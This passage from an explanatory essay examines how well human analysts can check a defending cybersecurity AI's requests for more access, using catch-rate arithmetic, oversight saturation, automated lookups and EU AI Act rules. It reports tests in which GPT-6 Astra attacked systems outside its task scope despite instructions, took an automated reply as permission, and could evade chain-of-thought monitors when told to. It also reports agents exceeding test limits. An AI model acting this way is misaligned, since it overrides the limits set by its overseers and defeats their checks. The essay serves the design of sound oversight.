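An analyst who can't investigate requests may do better by approving them all. As the discussion of the Carter Page case showed, deferring to the better-informed party makes sense when the share of bad requests is low enough. If 1% of requests are bad, approving everything is better than refusing everything unless a wrongful approval does more than 99 times as much harm as a sound approval does good. Isolating one laptop by mistake falls far below that ratio, but resetting every password in the company in response to a false alarm might exceed it.

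Review also has to justify the delay it causes. Let *D* be the average cost of holding up one request, including the analyst's time, and *H* the harm done by approving a bad one. Leaving aside wrongful refusals, review is worthwhile when

*pcH* > *D*

where *p* is again the share of bad requests and *c* the catch rate. With *p* at 1% and *c* at 13.6%, a bad approval must do at least 735 times as much harm as the average delay. With *c* at 89%, the figure is 112. A weak human check can therefore be worth having for a few drastic requests and be a waste of time for the rest.

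### Why the coding figures may not transfer

Security analysts might catch far more than 13.6% because reviewing requests would be their main job, which it wasn't for Anthropic's testers. Analysts also know what an intrusion looks like, while many developers may approve a dangerous command because they don't understand it.

On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, but a bad elevation request may look exactly like a good one. An analyst can't tell from the words "isolate these 14 computers" that the alarm is false. The testers also met one dangerous command per session, while an analyst on a quiet night shift might go days without seeing a bad request.

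The 89% figure can't safely be applied to a defending AI either. Its legitimate work includes locking people out, cutting off computers and reading sensitive logs, all of which an attacker might also do. A reviewer using the rules Anthropic wrote for coding agents would block many sound requests, and relaxing those rules would let more bad ones through. An attacker who learned how the reviewer decides could also shape the evidence to sway its decisions, which nobody was doing in the coding study.

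So these rates are useful for showing how much depends on the catch rate, but a company would have to measure its own.

### Reasons to expect a weaker check

A defending AI that requests more access also writes the case for granting it. Police officers do the same when applying for warrants, but the AI may be the only one that has read the millions of log entries behind its request. If an analyst asks for more evidence, the same AI selects that too.

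To find out more, she might read the AI's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI found that models of the Astra class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the models to evade the monitors, so it doesn't show that they would do so unprompted. But it does mean that a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that a request is sound.

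Agents can also act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can review. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this oversight saturation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report written at Australia's Gradient Institute for the federal industry department. They describe approval fatigue, a gradual loss of skill, and reviewers who trust the system's output so much that they stop forming their own view of the task. They warn that saturation can go unnoticed for a long time before it causes a visible failure.

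Reviewing a request is harder if the defender consists of several agents. One might watch the network, another investigate and a third write the request. Each may keep a readable log, but no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether people can follow such a system by giving reviewers a sample of finished cases and asking them to work out what happened and where someone could have intervened. A reviewer who can't do this afterwards, with time to spare, probably couldn't do it during an attack.

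Refusing a request is also riskier for the analyst here than in most of the other cases. If she refuses to isolate a computer and the intruder spreads from it, everyone will know whose decision it was, whereas a needless isolation only loses 14 people a morning's work. Her employer may want her to challenge the AI, but her incentives favour approval, most strongly during a real attack. An attacker can add to the pressure to approve by striking at night or setting off many alarms at once.

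### Reasons to expect a stronger one

A defending AI also works in an environment that records nearly everything, which gives its approver advantages that the surveillance court's judges didn't have. If the AI claims that an account logged in to 14 computers, software can look up those logins on a separate server and attach the results to the request, so the approver has evidence that the AI did not select.

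Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of bad requests have a defect that a reader could see, and the analyst notices half of these, so 20% of bad requests are caught. If automatic lookups exposed and reliably flagged defects in another 30% of bad requests, the catch rate would rise to 50%, even if the analyst read no more carefully.

Lookups work best on factual claims. They can confirm that a login took place but not that the AI needs to read someone's e-mail logs. They also depend on logs that neither the intruder nor the AI can change. The six agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs and requiring a human to approve any request to delete them.

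Planted test requests are much easier to arrange here than in a court, because a company can send its analyst an invented alert whenever it likes, as long as approving it has no effect. Reid and colleagues recommend such tests. They also suggest rejudging real past requests with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. The difference would show how much of the problem is due to workload. A company would presumably suspend the planted tests during a real attack, so they wouldn't measure its analyst's catch rate when it matters most.

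The company can also insist on narrow requests. Controlling all 5,000 computers for a day gives the AI 120,000 computer-hours of access, while controlling 14 computers for an hour gives it 14. Approving an unjustified request can do far less damage if the request is narrow, although narrow requests are no more likely to be justified.

If requests must be narrow, the AI has to ask more often. If each broad request became five narrow ones, the 200 requests a day would become 1,000, and the analyst's time for each would fall from 2.4 minutes to 29 seconds. A company could avoid this by approving some narrow actions in advance, such as isolating up to five office computers for an hour, but it would then rely on the limits it had set instead of on anyone's scrutiny of the individual request.

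### Evidence on agents that exceed their scope

Sign-off protects a company only if the AI asks when it should and accepts the answer. Tests and incidents in 2026 showed that some advanced models don't always stay within the limits set for them.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it on difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulated environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a complete supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people would install, on a target outside the scope of the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. No real system was involved, and OpenAI's usual filters against such activity were off. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still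 occasionally attacked others.

AISI's report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), acknowledges that the model may have recognized the simulation, which may have driven some of its behaviour. A model might attack targets it takes to be fake and leave real ones alone. AISI still found the results concerning, partly because the model often reasoned about the scope of the task before going beyond it.

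In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra broke safety and security rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings may be right, since AISI designed its test around a kind of failure that had already occurred, while OpenAI's result covers a broad range of situations. Neither finding gives a failure rate for a defender AI working in a company.

In the AISI test, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A busy analyst who types "do what you think is best" could have the same effect. Approval is safer if it consists of issuing a credential, because then a vague answer doesn't grant any access.

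In the summer of 2026, AISI discovered that some agents in its own evaluations had acted outside the limits of the tests. Its review of 122 runs found 19 such actions across 10 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Some of the overreach may therefore have come from poor instructions, which are easier for a company to improve than a model is.

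AISI's expert team, which had the authority to stop everything, ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. That would have been fast enough for even the fastest run in the later network test, if the alert had come early.

AISI explained that the agent had persistently pursued the objective it was given, SecurityBrief UK reports. A defender AI told to "stop the intruder" could likewise look for ways around a refusal. But the agents in these tests were told to attack something, and the other 2026 incidents that Help Net Security lists, including the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, also involved systems being tested. These cases show that a defender AI might exceed its permissions, but not how often it would.

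### Which requests should reach a person

Reid and colleagues would have automated rules handle low-risk, easily reversed actions and have a human review requests that are high-impact, irreversible, unusual or ones in which the system has little confidence. They also want organizations to cap each reviewer's workload, and to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add staff when requests exceed the cap. Slowing down a defending AI during an attack is a bad option, so in practice a company would need more analysts on call.

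If 10 of the 200 daily requests were consequential, the analyst would have 48 minutes for each. She could phone the administrator, read the logs and ask a colleague. If bad requests were spread evenly, she would see one about every ten working days. That is rare enough for her to start missing them, but planting one bad request each day would raise the proportion of bad requests among those she reviews from 1% to 10%.

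The remaining 190 requests would include 1.9 bad ones a day, so this approach only works if those are easy to undo. The company also has to sort the requests correctly. If it relies on the AI's description to decide which requests are routine, a bad request can skip review because the AI made it sound harmless. The company should sort by the action requested, so that a person reviews any reset of an administrator's password, whatever reason the AI gives.

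Others would have an automated reviewer check requests first and send people only the ones it blocks. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. With that error rate and the 89% catch rate, it would block between two and three of the 200 requests a day, and about 70% of those blocks would be correct. That is few enough that an analyst could investigate each one thoroughly.

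The result then depends on who makes the final decision. In Anthropic's study, only 13% of the dangerous commands were stopped by both the automated reviewer and the tester. If a person could overrule every block, and was no more careful than the testers, the share of dangerous commands stopped would fall from 89% to 13%. An analyst who knows that the reviewer has objected should do better, but a company might still require a second person to agree before anyone overrules a block on a drastic action. The six agencies similarly suggest that high-stakes actions should need the agreement of several AI agents and a human.

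They also recommend graduated autonomy, giving an agent more independence as people come to understand its behaviour. But a company might judge the AI's reliability by how often analysts approve its requests. If 1% of requests are bad and the analysts catch 13.6% of those, they refuse only about one request in 735. The AI would look more than seven times as reliable as it is, and poor checking might then lead the company to relax the checks. The company could avoid this mistake by auditing approved requests or measuring the analysts' catch rate.

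Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that laws and policies often require people to oversee algorithms when people can't do the job well, and that this gives false assurance about flawed systems. He would require an institution to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts the system. He was discussing government decisions about people, where speed matters less, but his argument applies at least as strongly to an analyst who has 2.4 minutes per request.

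Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interrupt the system and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

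Many defender AIs will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. AI systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure count as high-risk, but the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. For covered systems, the article requires effective oversight but sets no minimum catch rate. A provider could supply a clear screen and a working stop button, and the analyst might still approve nearly everything.

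A company could voluntarily meet Green's standard with fairly little effort. Planting one bad request a day would give it about 60 results after two months, enough to distinguish an analyst who catches 80% of bad requests from one who catches 14%.
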